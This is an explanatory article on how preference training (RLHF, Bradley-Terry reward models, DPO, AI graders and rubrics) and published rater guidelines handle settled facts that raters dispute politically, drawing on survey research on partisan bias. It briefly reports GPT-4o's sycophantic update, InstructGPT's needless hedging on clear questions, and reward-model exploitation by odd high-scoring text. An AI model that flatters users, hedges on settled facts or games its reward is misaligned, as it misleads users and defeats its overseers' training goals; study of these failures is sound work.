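# How AI training from human ratings handles facts that raters dispute politically

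## How human ratings shape a language model's answers

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers build a chatbot from such a model in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. During pre-training, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and many common errors from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then narrows down which of these the model produces when someone asks it a question. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how the company built ChatGPT in these two stages, and adds that fine-tuning relied on human reviewers who rated possible outputs under written guidelines.

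The best-known way of using such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, usually paid contractors, compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model until it tends to write the kind of answers the raters preferred. The preference pipeline is the whole process, from the instructions raters receive, through their ratings, to the tuned model.

Developers began training models on human preferences for tasks that have no single right answer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the examples of which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Developers can often check the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code by machine. A factual question on a political subject may also have a right answer, but no simple program can check a paragraph of prose for it, so raters judge these answers too.

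### One question, two answers, one vote

Suppose a user asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and the model in training writes two candidate answers. The direct answer accurately says yes in three sentences and names greenhouse gases from fossil fuels as the main cause. The "debated" answer spends three friendly paragraphs on the sun, natural cycles and human emissions, and wrongly concludes that scientists have yet to settle the matter. Both answers come from the model itself because, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, different models have different writing habits, and ratings are most useful for training when they concern text from the same family of models.

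A rater reads the two answers side by side, with the developer's written guidelines on what counts as a better answer. Outsiders seldom see these guidelines. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early example of the whole procedure. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. These raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

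The rater then records a preference. Some interfaces offer a graded scale, such as the eight-point one in Anthropic's early work, which runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that even there, the developers reduced the rating to a binary signal before training, with one answer chosen and the other rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time and split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. The rater's reasons do not enter the calculation in either format. A "chosen" label marks an answer only as better than the alternative, and both answers in a pair can be wrong.

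### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters cannot score every answer a language model will give, so developers usually train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how much raters would like an answer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns this prediction as a single number. It is often a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number.

Raters supply choices, however, and not numbers. Most developers bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in a form equivalent to this:

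P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, the question about warming. The symbols y₁ and y₂ stand for the two answers, say the direct one and the debated one, and y₁ ≻ y₂ means that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. P is the probability of that preference given the prompt. The reward r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The logistic function σ converts the difference in scores, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point gives the direct answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

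Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate unknown scores from observed votes. For each recorded pair, the developer computes a penalty, −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where y_w is the winning answer and y_l is the losing one. The penalty is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the winner three points higher than the loser, and about 3.05 if it scores the winner three points lower. The training procedure adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all pairs. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

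The formula makes the strong assumption that a single hidden score for each answer underlies all raters' votes. It has no variable for the rater, so a disagreement between two camps of raters can appear only as a narrower gap between scores. It also has no variable for truth, so the direct answer gets a high reward only if raters chose it or chose answers that resemble it.

### Tuning the model on the votes

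In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm is set up to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the tuned model has drifted from the version it started as. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. Without the penalty, the model could produce strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those that raters saw.

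InstructGPT went through this step on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the raters' preferences shaped its answers to those prompts only by generalisation. This had both good and bad effects. Raters preferred outputs from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it also hedged too much, at times telling users that a simple question had no single answer when it had a fairly clear one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions to reward epistemic humility had led raters to favour hedged answers, and that the reward model had picked up the pattern.

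Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known result that, for any reward function, the best possible tuned model under the drift penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model writes answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the starting model. Because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. The developer can then replace the reward with the log-ratio term and train the language model directly on the votes, making chosen answers more likely and rejected answers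 less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among DPO's advantages. DPO still relies on the same votes and the same assumption behind them. Rafailov and colleagues remark in their introduction that a model should know of a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its answers. DPO can achieve this only if the raters' choices favour the correct answer.

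### AI graders, principles and rubrics

In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI grader, a model that does the rater's job, costs less than a cent. He describes AI feedback as by now the default. The earliest large-scale example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 for its Claude models. Its developers wrote a list of principles, including questions such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using those principles, and the developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. A grader then received a prompt, some of the principles and two answers marked A and B, and picked the better one. This choice replaced the human vote, and the rest of the pipeline stayed the same.

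A newer practice replaces the comparison with a checklist. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a structured set of criteria for judging an answer. They treat a constitution as the general case, with principles that apply to every prompt, whereas a rubric may apply to only one. An AI grader scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. In the simplest version, used in *RubricArmor* (2026), every criterion is pass or fail with equal weight, and the reward is the share of criteria passed. In tests reported in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training on such checklists clearly outperformed training on overall scores from a rating scale.

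A rubric for the warming question might give equal credit for naming human activity as the main cause, explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat, mentioning natural factors, and keeping a neutral tone. The debated answer could miss only the main cause and score 0.75. The direct answer could omit natural factors and get the same score. Unequal weights are meant to prevent such ties. One template that Lambert reproduces includes an instruction for the rubric-writing model to mark critical facts as "essential", because omitting them invalidates the answer. A rubric can score accuracy separately from style, which a single vote cannot do, but a person or a model must first write down what the accurate answer is.

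AI graders have not replaced human raters. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, and nobody outside them knows the exact mix of human and AI judgements behind current models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's commentary on its public rulebook for model behaviour, describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override only by explicit instruction. OpenAI adds that no single method teaches a model all the behaviour in the rulebook. Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the training behind the truthfulness default consists of preference votes.

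### What goes into a single vote

A rater who picks the answer that calls the cause of global warming debated might have liked its friendly tone, taken its length for thoroughness, or disliked being told that people cause the warming. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Lambert describes a reward model as compressing honesty, helpfulness, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the rater's psychology and culture. How politically comfortable the rater is with an answer also goes into that number.

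Researchers can partly separate the qualities that raters reward when many people have rated answers to the same prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models that 1,396 people had scored from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, and lists and headings with 1.9 more. Language of refusal, or reminders that the writer is only an AI, was associated with 2.1 fewer. The association with length was 1.7 points stronger in conversations about controversial topics. People also judged longer answers to be more "factual and informative". These results suggest that a short, correct answer to a contentious question starts at a disadvantage. They do not prove that raters mistake length for truth, because the survey put "factual"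 and "informative" into one item, and a longer answer may well be more informative.

Votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer, show a similar pattern. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found that, across 137,293 votes, each standard deviation of heavier bold text use went with 11% higher odds of winning, and each standard deviation of more varied vocabulary with 17% higher odds. These are associations, and good answers may simply tend to have both features. Zilinskas and colleagues also stress that such votes do not directly measure factual accuracy. Another paper on the site's data, *compar:IA* (2026), raises the possibility that longer and more confident answers beat cautious ones of similar informational quality.

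User approval can also change a model that is already in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, after training it with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks were therefore only one possible cause, but the episode shows how much a model's behavior can depend on the balance between user approval and the other signals used to reward it.

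On most factual questions that balance is easy to strike, because raters who recognise a correct answer usually prefer it, and InstructGPT was more truthful than the model it came from. The warming question is harder. Some raters will know the direct answer is right, some will have no view, and some will reject it because of the politics they associate with it, but their ratings all take the same form. What does a model learn when many raters dislike the accurate answer?

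## Settled facts that raters dispute, and why they dispute them

A majority of raters can be wrong about what causes global warming, but not about whether a carbon tax is fair, because that question has no correct answer. A developer who wants to treat the two kinds of question differently needs a definition that separates them.

An empirical claim is settled when the evidence is strong enough that qualified investigators no longer seriously dispute it. A contested settled claim is one that a substantial, politically identifiable part of the rater pool rejects. The evidence determines whether a claim is settled and the make-up of the pool determines whether it is contested, so a claim can be settled, contested, both or neither.

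| | Not politically contested | Politically contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled** | Water boils at 212°F (100°C) at sea level. | Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. |
| **Open** | Dark matter consists of particles that nobody has yet detected. | The COVID-19 virus first reached people through a laboratory accident. |

Raters who are wrong about the cause of global warming mostly err in the same direction, so majority voting doesn't cancel out their errors, and a model can learn them as a pattern during training. Majority voting causes little trouble with an undisputed fact such as the boiling point of water, because raters who know it choose the right answer and the others' guesses mostly cancel out. On a question that is still open, the best answer usually describes the uncertainty, so a rater who insists on a confident answer for either side is mistaken.

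"Substantial" and "politically identifiable" leave room for judgement. If 2% of raters reject a claim for unrelated reasons, their disagreement is ordinary noise. If 30% reject it and most of them support the same party, the claim is contested. The definition sets no threshold between these cases, and a developer needs to know something about the raters' politics to apply it. A claim can also move from one cell to another. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, point out that any factual issue may become politicised, as climate change did, and that cultures differ in what they regard as political, so a list of contested settled claims should specify the date and country it applies to.

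### Disagreements that only look factual

Many political disputes among raters are not about settled facts. *Fact-opinion differentiation*, an article based on a 2019 survey of Americans, uses the standard distinction between statements of fact, which objective evidence can prove or disprove, and statements of opinion, which depend on values and preferences. "The unemployment rate is 3.7%" is a statement of fact, and "unemployment is too high" is an opinion. A false statement of fact, such as the article's example "2 + 2 = 22", is still a statement of fact.

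Vague wording makes some statements hard to classify. The survey included "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017" as a statement of fact. According to the article, however, it is a borderline case because "significant" has no fixed threshold, although the group had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year. The statement that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections" is also borderline, because two people could agree on the number of fraudulent ballots and still disagree about how many it takes to undermine a result.

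When two answers use different loaded terms, a rater who prefers one may be objecting only to the other's vocabulary. For example, one answer may refer to "illegal aliens" and another to "undocumented immigrants", while both correctly state that these people have some rights under the US Constitution. Ratings of sentences that join a fact to a policy are even harder to interpret. Someone who opposes carbon taxes might reject "people are warming the planet, so governments should tax carbon" while accepting its first half.

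A developer can check for these problems by rewriting the claim to leave out the policy, use neutral terms, and name a measure and a period. If raters still divide along party lines over a rewritten claim such as "human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950", they disagree about a fact.

### Four hard cases

The warming claim passes this check, and in the United States the right disputes it more than the left does. A definition that picked out only the right's errors would deserve suspicion, so it matters whether the left makes errors of the same kind. People often suggest the safety record of nuclear power as an example. To test this, pollsters would have to ask how many deaths nuclear power has caused per unit of electricity, not whether people favour new reactors, because someone may accept that the number is low and still oppose nuclear power over cost or waste.

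Unemployment under President Reagan is a better-documented example. It fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) recount in *You Cannot be Serious* that only about 30% of strong Democrats in a 1988 national survey said unemployment had improved over that period, compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans. Eight years later, under the Democrat Bill Clinton, the federal budget deficit had fallen from $255 billion to $22 billion, and 39% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans said it had decreased. Which party rejects an economic fact seems to depend a good deal on which party holds the presidency.

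The origin of COVID-19 shows how a claim can be treated as settled too early. A July 2020 survey, published as *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, scored respondents as wrong if they thought the virus was man-made in a Chinese laboratory, in line with what the article describes as the scientific consensus at the time. Scientists and intelligence agencies have since disagreed about whether the outbreak began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. A virus that escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily man-made, since staff may have collected it in the wild. Developers would therefore penalise raters unfairly if they applied a gold label (an answer fixed in advance as correct) written in 2020 for the man-made claim to the claim that the virus escaped from a laboratory.

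Crime figures depend on how crime is measured. The FBI counts offences that the police record, while the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a sample of households about crimes they have experienced, including unreported ones. For 2022, the FBI's first estimate showed a small fall in violent crime, but the household survey showed a rise. The claim "Violent crime fell in 2022" is therefore too imprecise to call settled. It is settled that the FBI's first estimate showed a fall, but that is a much narrower claim, and an answer that gives only that estimate could mislead.

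### Tests of whether a claim is settled

Expert consensus is the most familiar test of whether a fact is settled. It is practical because a developer can look up the positions of scientific bodies without redoing the science. Its main weakness is that agreement is weaker evidence when the experts' judgements aren't independent. A hundred specialists who rely on the same early dataset, or who hesitate to disagree with their colleagues on a politically charged question, provide much less evidence than a hundred who reached their conclusions separately. The test also shifts part of the dispute to the choice of experts, because people who reject a claim often reject the experts the developer chose.

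Official statistics work well for narrow quantities such as last month's unemployment rate. But they establish only what an agency measured, and political arguments are usually about something broader. A person who calls the official unemployment rate misleading because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work is disputing the definition, and that dispute can't be resolved by citing the agency's figure. Agencies also revise their figures, and governments can pressure them.

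A third approach is to check whether independent lines of evidence agree. For global warming, the chemical signature of the carbon in the air points to fossil fuels, and the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, a pattern that a brighter sun would not cause. Such agreement is strong evidence because independent findings multiply the odds. If each of three independent findings is ten times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, someone who starts at even odds should end at 1,000 to 1 in favour. If all three rest on the same flawed instrument, the odds may be no better than 10 to 1. Telling these situations apart takes expertise, and a rater with a few minutes for each comparison can't do it.

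Convergence of evidence comes closest to explaining why a claim deserves to be called settled. In practice, developers will mostly have to rely on expert consensus as a sign that the evidence has converged, and on official statistics when the claim is tied to a specific measure. Both are unreliable for new questions, as the COVID-19 case shows.

### Missing knowledge and different sources

Raters may reject an accurate answer because they don't know the subject. When Prior and colleagues asked nationally representative samples ten questions about the US economy, fewer than 3% of respondents could estimate the poverty rate to within one percentage point, and party loyalty can't explain most of those errors.

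Some evidence on familiarity comes from *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024), a Swiss project that trained a model to express the positions of different parties. A hired annotator with a degree in political science chose the better of two model answers and rated, from 1 to 5, how well they knew the party's position on the issue. The research team and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed 40 pairs of answers at length and treated their joint verdicts as the gold standard.

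The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the main result, the annotator's kappa with the gold standard was 0.55. It was 0.34 where the annotator had less than a "reasonable guess" about the party's position, and 0.61 where they were quite sure or certain. In a two-way choice with 50% agreement by chance, kappas of 0.34 and 0.61 would mean agreeing about 67% and 80% of the time.

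This result comes from one person judging party positions, and the gold standard is too small to measure the effect precisely. Still, it suggests that raters can tell when their own labels are weak, and asking them takes little effort. However, familiarity with a subject doesn't remove partisan bias. In Prior and colleagues' data, people who knew more about politics gave more correct answers about the economy, but under normal survey conditions their answers also leaned further towards their own party.

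Raters can also be confidently wrong because they trust different sources. In the July 2020 survey, respondents chose one of five news reports to read before each question about COVID-19. Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to pick a right-leaning outlet. Democrats were 23 points more likely to pick a mainstream outlet and 9 points more likely to pick a health expert. Offering money for correct answers did not significantly change these choices, so people seem to have regarded their usual sources as the reliable ones. Some of the partisan reports omitted the fact being asked about, so a rater who conscientiously looks up a claim can still get it wrong.

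### Facts mistaken for opinions

A rater may also favour the "debated" answer about global warming without doubting the science. Anyone who thinks the cause of warming is a matter of opinion will find an answer fair if it presents two sides and pushy if it picks one.

People often confuse factual statements with opinions. When Pew Research Center asked 5,035 US adults in early 2018 to sort news statements into the two categories, a statement's political appeal influenced how both Republicans and Democrats classified it. *Fact-opinion differentiation* reports a 2019 survey that used ten of Pew's statements and two new ones. Respondents classified 59.9% of the statements correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance. The hardest item was the false claim that "the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old", which only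 26% recognised as a statement of fact rather than an opinion. The article suggests that many people thought the claim was wrong but that others were entitled to believe it. A rater who reasons this way about a settled claim may not mark a false answer as wrong.

Part of the partisan pattern in such tests comes from people using the question to express a view. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran four experiments with 10,614 respondents in the United States and Israel. Some respondents classified a statement straight away, while others could first say whether they agreed with it or thought it accurate. Classifying straight away widened the gap between political camps by about 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel, so a gap that would otherwise be 10 points appeared as 15 or 16 in the American surveys.

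Accuracy did not improve, though. Some people had known the right classification but withheld it to make a political point, while others had chosen the right one only because it suited their side. Letting people vent first removed both effects. Developers could similarly ask raters whether they like an answer before asking whether it is accurate. On this evidence, they should expect this to make labels less partisan but not more accurate.

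### Partisan cheerleading

Some people who give a wrong answer to a political question know the right one. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review article, uses the term "cheerleading" for giving an answer one doesn't believe in order to support one's party. It cites work by Schaffner and Luks, who showed Americans photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose the visibly smaller Trump crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Most of that 15% could probably see that Obama's crowd was larger.

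For questions without such plain evidence, researchers have tried paying people to be accurate. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) models how a person weighs cheering for a party against a payment, and tests the model in two experiments. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a correct answer pays $1 and a Democrat thinks it 80% likely that unemployment fell under a Republican president. Saying that it rose gives up 60 cents on average, so the Democrat will say so only if cheering is worth more than that. Now suppose that "don't know" pays 60 cents. Someone who thinks the two answers equally likely would earn only 50 cents on average by guessing, and so has a reason to admit ignorance instead of guessing in the party's favour.

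In experiments by Bullock and colleagues, small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. The researchers concluded that the apparent gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". They also found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this.

Prior and colleagues tested the same idea in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. Some respondents received $1 or $2 for each correct answer about the economy, and time limits made it harder to look answers up. The researchers called an error congenial if it made the respondent's party look better and uncongenial if it made the party look worse. They defined partisan bias as the difference between the shares of congenial and uncongenial errors. Across both studies, payment reduced the bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage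 points. The 2008 study also tried a free alternative, an on-screen message telling people it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could.

| 2008 study | Congenial errors | Correct answers | Uncongenial errors | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

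The appeal reduced bias about as much as money did but left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, so it seems to have made people's mistakes less partisan without reducing their number. The estimates are rough because each condition had only 200 to 250 partisans. Mentioning President Bush in the question roughly halved the effect of the incentives, although that difference could be due to chance.

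Later experiments differ on how far the result extends. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, offered incentives on topics including climate change and gun sales, and let people search for information before answering. This reduced the partisan divide by one third, according to Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*. In their own experiment around the 2024 US election, paying for accurate inflation forecasts narrowed the gap between the parties by about 70%. Forecasts are especially open to cheerleading, though, because nobody knows the right answer when making one.

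Incentives for accuracy have changed answers much less on some of the most heated subjects. In the July 2020 survey, paying 25 cents per question raised accuracy about COVID-19 by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and paying $1 raised it by 3. Without payment, the gap between the parties was 29 points. Fahey (2022), prompted by false beliefs about the 2020 election and the pandemic, encouraged Republicans and independents to be accurate and found no drop in how often they endorsed partisan misperceptions. Graham and Yair (2023) found little sign that people who said the election was stolen were insincere, though only about half of them were confident and the rest were making their best guess. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes a study that found party gaps over the economy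 after Trump's return to office may also be sincere.

Matthew Graham has reanalysed 44 of these studies, covering 242 survey questions. His main result is the title of a summary of his work, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. The true share could be larger, because a small payment may not stop everyone from cheerleading. It could also be smaller, because payment may lead people to work harder on a question or to give the answer they think the researcher wants. On present evidence, most raters who reject a settled claim probably either believe what they say or are guessing.

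### What raters are paid for

Contractors who compare AI answers for a living may behave differently from the survey respondents in these experiments, because they work under instructions and someone may check their work. But employers usually pay them for how much they rate or how often they agree with other raters, not in the way that reduced partisan bias in the experiments.

Raters who are paid per task lose money when they check facts. A rater who earns the equivalent of $20 an hour loses $1 by spending three minutes looking up a claim. This encourages raters to rely on first impressions, where party loyalty and a preference for long, friendly answers have the most influence.

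Paying raters to agree with each other can reward errors. Suppose that 60% of a pool prefers an answer that calls global warming "debated", and that a rater earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Voting for the accurate answer wins the bonus 40% of the time, compared with 60% for the other answer, so even a rater who knows the science would earn more on average by voting for the inaccurate one. A politically balanced pool would change these odds, but the bonus would still reward raters for predicting their colleagues' votes instead of checking the claim.

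Paying for correct answers, as the experiments did, avoids this problem but requires gold labels. Survey researchers would see a flaw if people only reported what they think the payer considers correct. A developer may not mind, because a rater who privately rejects the science but marks the accurate answer as better still produces an accurate label. But in 2020, the same incentive would have been just as effective at getting raters to endorse a premature verdict on the origin of COVID-19.

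## What rater guidelines tell raters to do

Written guidelines are a cheaper way than bonuses to deal with raters who doubt a settled claim. A developer could write that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and that raters should mark down any answer that denies it, whatever they personally believe. The guidelines that have become public are seldom so direct. They consist mostly of general rules, and raters have to work out which rule fits the answers they are rating. When people dispute a settled claim for political reasons, it matters whether the rules separate facts from opinions and what they require raters to do about such disputes.

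Few rater guidelines are public. OpenAI has published instructions it gave to InstructGPT's raters, as well as reviewer guidelines dated July 2022, which it released in February 2023 amid complaints about political bias in ChatGPT. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on guidelines it had reviewed from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its raters "tutors". OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public rulebooks for models, not raters. This section includes them because an AI grader can apply them directly and a company can base its instructions to human raters on them.

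### Truthfulness against helpfulness in InstructGPT

InstructGPT's raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims can conflict, and when raters labelled the training data, OpenAI had them prioritize helpfulness to the user. The reward model therefore learned from ratings that put helpfulness first. Only in the final evaluations did truthfulness and harmlessness take priority.

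The instructions for those final evaluations define a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. In one political example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The answer should reject the premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. This is a firm rule against false balance, but the example is an easy one because anyone can check whether Clinton went to jail.

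Even in the final evaluations, a less truthful answer could win. OpenAI told raters to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. On the warming question, a conscientious rater who thinks scientists are still divided could follow all of these instructions and still choose the wrong answer. The answer that says scientists are still debating is longer and friendlier, so it may well seem much more helpful. The rater sees no loss of truthfulness, and a general question about the climate isn't among the examples of high-stakes domains. For borderline cases, OpenAI advised raters to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, which again relies on the rater's own preferences.

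OpenAI kept labels on the reward model's training prompts, which marked 7.7% as requesting opinionated content and 1.1% as requesting a moral judgement. But the ranking rules it published with the paper did not use these labels, so raters weighed truthfulness against helpfulness the same way for a question about the cause of global warming as for one about carbon taxes.

The guidelines leave so much to raters' judgement that the choice of raters matters a great deal. People applying to be raters for InstructGPT flagged sensitive text, including political text, and ranked sets of answers. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its own researchers' labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. It also scored the applicants' replies to delicate prompts out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6, and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

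This kind of screening favours people who judge answers as the researchers do. When a claim is factually settled but politically disputed, that helps if the researchers are right and the screening test includes such claims. It also makes raters likely to share any blind spots the researchers have.

It isn't clear that the screening made raters more consistent. Raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, slightly less than the 77% for a separate group from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test. Neither average shows much about agreement on political facts. If settled but politically disputed claims made up 2% of comparisons and raters agreed on them half the time, overall agreement would fall by only about half a percentage point.

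The raters' politics are also unknown. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and only 19 raters answered its voluntary survey. Most of them came from the United States or Southeast Asia, and about three quarters were under 35. The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not political views, so nobody can say what share of the raters would have rejected the scientific account of global warming.

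### Separating facts from opinions

OpenAI addressed politics more directly in its July 2022 guidelines. It told reviewers to favour answers that avoided taking sides on controversial topics and offered to describe different viewpoints instead. Where possible, the model should break politically loaded questions into simpler informational ones. For example, a user who asks whether climate policy is a scam could get separate answers about what a policy requires, what it costs and what causes the warming it is meant to limit.

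This advice is useful because it isolates the parts of a political argument that have a correct answer. But the question "What causes the warming?" is still both informational and controversial, so the model should answer it under one rule and describe viewpoints under the other. In an essay accompanying the guidelines, OpenAI added that reviewers should not favour any political group. A reviewer could take that as a reason to be wary of an accurate answer that happens to suit one party.

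The Model Spec separates factual questions from moral ones more clearly. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as the legality of euthanasia, the model should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where no valid opposing perspective exists, the model should give a straightforward answer without "false neutrality". These rules favour the direct answer about warming if the person or model applying them recognises the question as factual and the opposing view as invalid.

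Anthropic made a similar distinction in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state it plainly, even if some people will not welcome it.

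Of the documents compared here, Anthropic's comes closest to a rule for settled claims that the public disputes, because under it disagreement justifies reticence only when it is among informed people. Graders must still decide who counts as informed, and someone who distrusts climate scientists will answer differently from someone who trusts them.

The examples give raters little help with politically disputed facts. Anthropic illustrates clear evidence with the roundness of the earth, and OpenAI's factual example asks whether the earth is flat, but no major party disputes the earth's shape. OpenAI and xAI also included a question that weighs misgendering someone against a nuclear war, a kind of question that the investor Marc Andreessen has used to test chatbots. Such examples may prevent a notorious bad answer, but raters learn little from them about harder questions. In *OpenAI Updates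 Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this criticism of many new examples in the October 2026 revision, whose answers he calls overdetermined. Raters would learn more from an example about vaccines, warming or the economy under a particular president, but it would expose the company to more political criticism.

The way a user words a request also affects which rule applies. The four requests below all concern the climate.

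| Request | Rule that applies | What the rater must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is human activity the main cause of recent warming? | Give the answer that the evidence supports. | Whether the evidence is clear |
| Why can't scientists agree on what is causing the warming? | Correct the false premise. | Whether the premise is false |
| Write an argument for using more fossil fuels. | Write the argument. | Whether it may include false claims about the climate |
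| Should governments tax carbon? | Present the main arguments without taking a stance. | Which claims within those arguments need correcting |

For the first two requests, the rater has to answer the disputed question before applying the rule. A rater who believes scientists are divided will see no false premise to correct.

The third request comes from the 2022 guidelines, in which OpenAI wanted the model to comply without adding qualifiers. A fair case for a policy of using more fossil fuels can rest on cost and reliability without any false statement, but a persuasive essay might also claim that burning them has no effect on the climate. OpenAI asked the model to deal with false premises in a user's question, but that instruction doesn't cover false claims in an argument the user has requested. A reviewer comparing an honest but weaker essay with a dishonest but stronger one would have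 to guess which OpenAI preferred. The 2025 Model Spec also asks the model to argue for positions across the spectrum of opinion, but it allows more context. In its example of a requested argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer begins by noting that his regime caused millions of deaths.

Google's published guidelines for people who rate search results give a more concrete test. They call for the lowest rating for pages with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus. Raters can look up that consensus, so their own view of the science matters less. However, the rule covers only harmful claims on web pages, and Google uses these ratings to evaluate its search engine. The guidelines do not show what instructions raters of Google's Gemini models receive.

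### How much space to give a rejected view

Even raters who agree on the facts may disagree about how much an answer should say about the other side. For topics with several perspectives, the October 2025 Model Spec says to give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence match on many topics. They diverge when a claim is settled by evidence but politically disputed, because many people then accept a view that has little evidence behind it.

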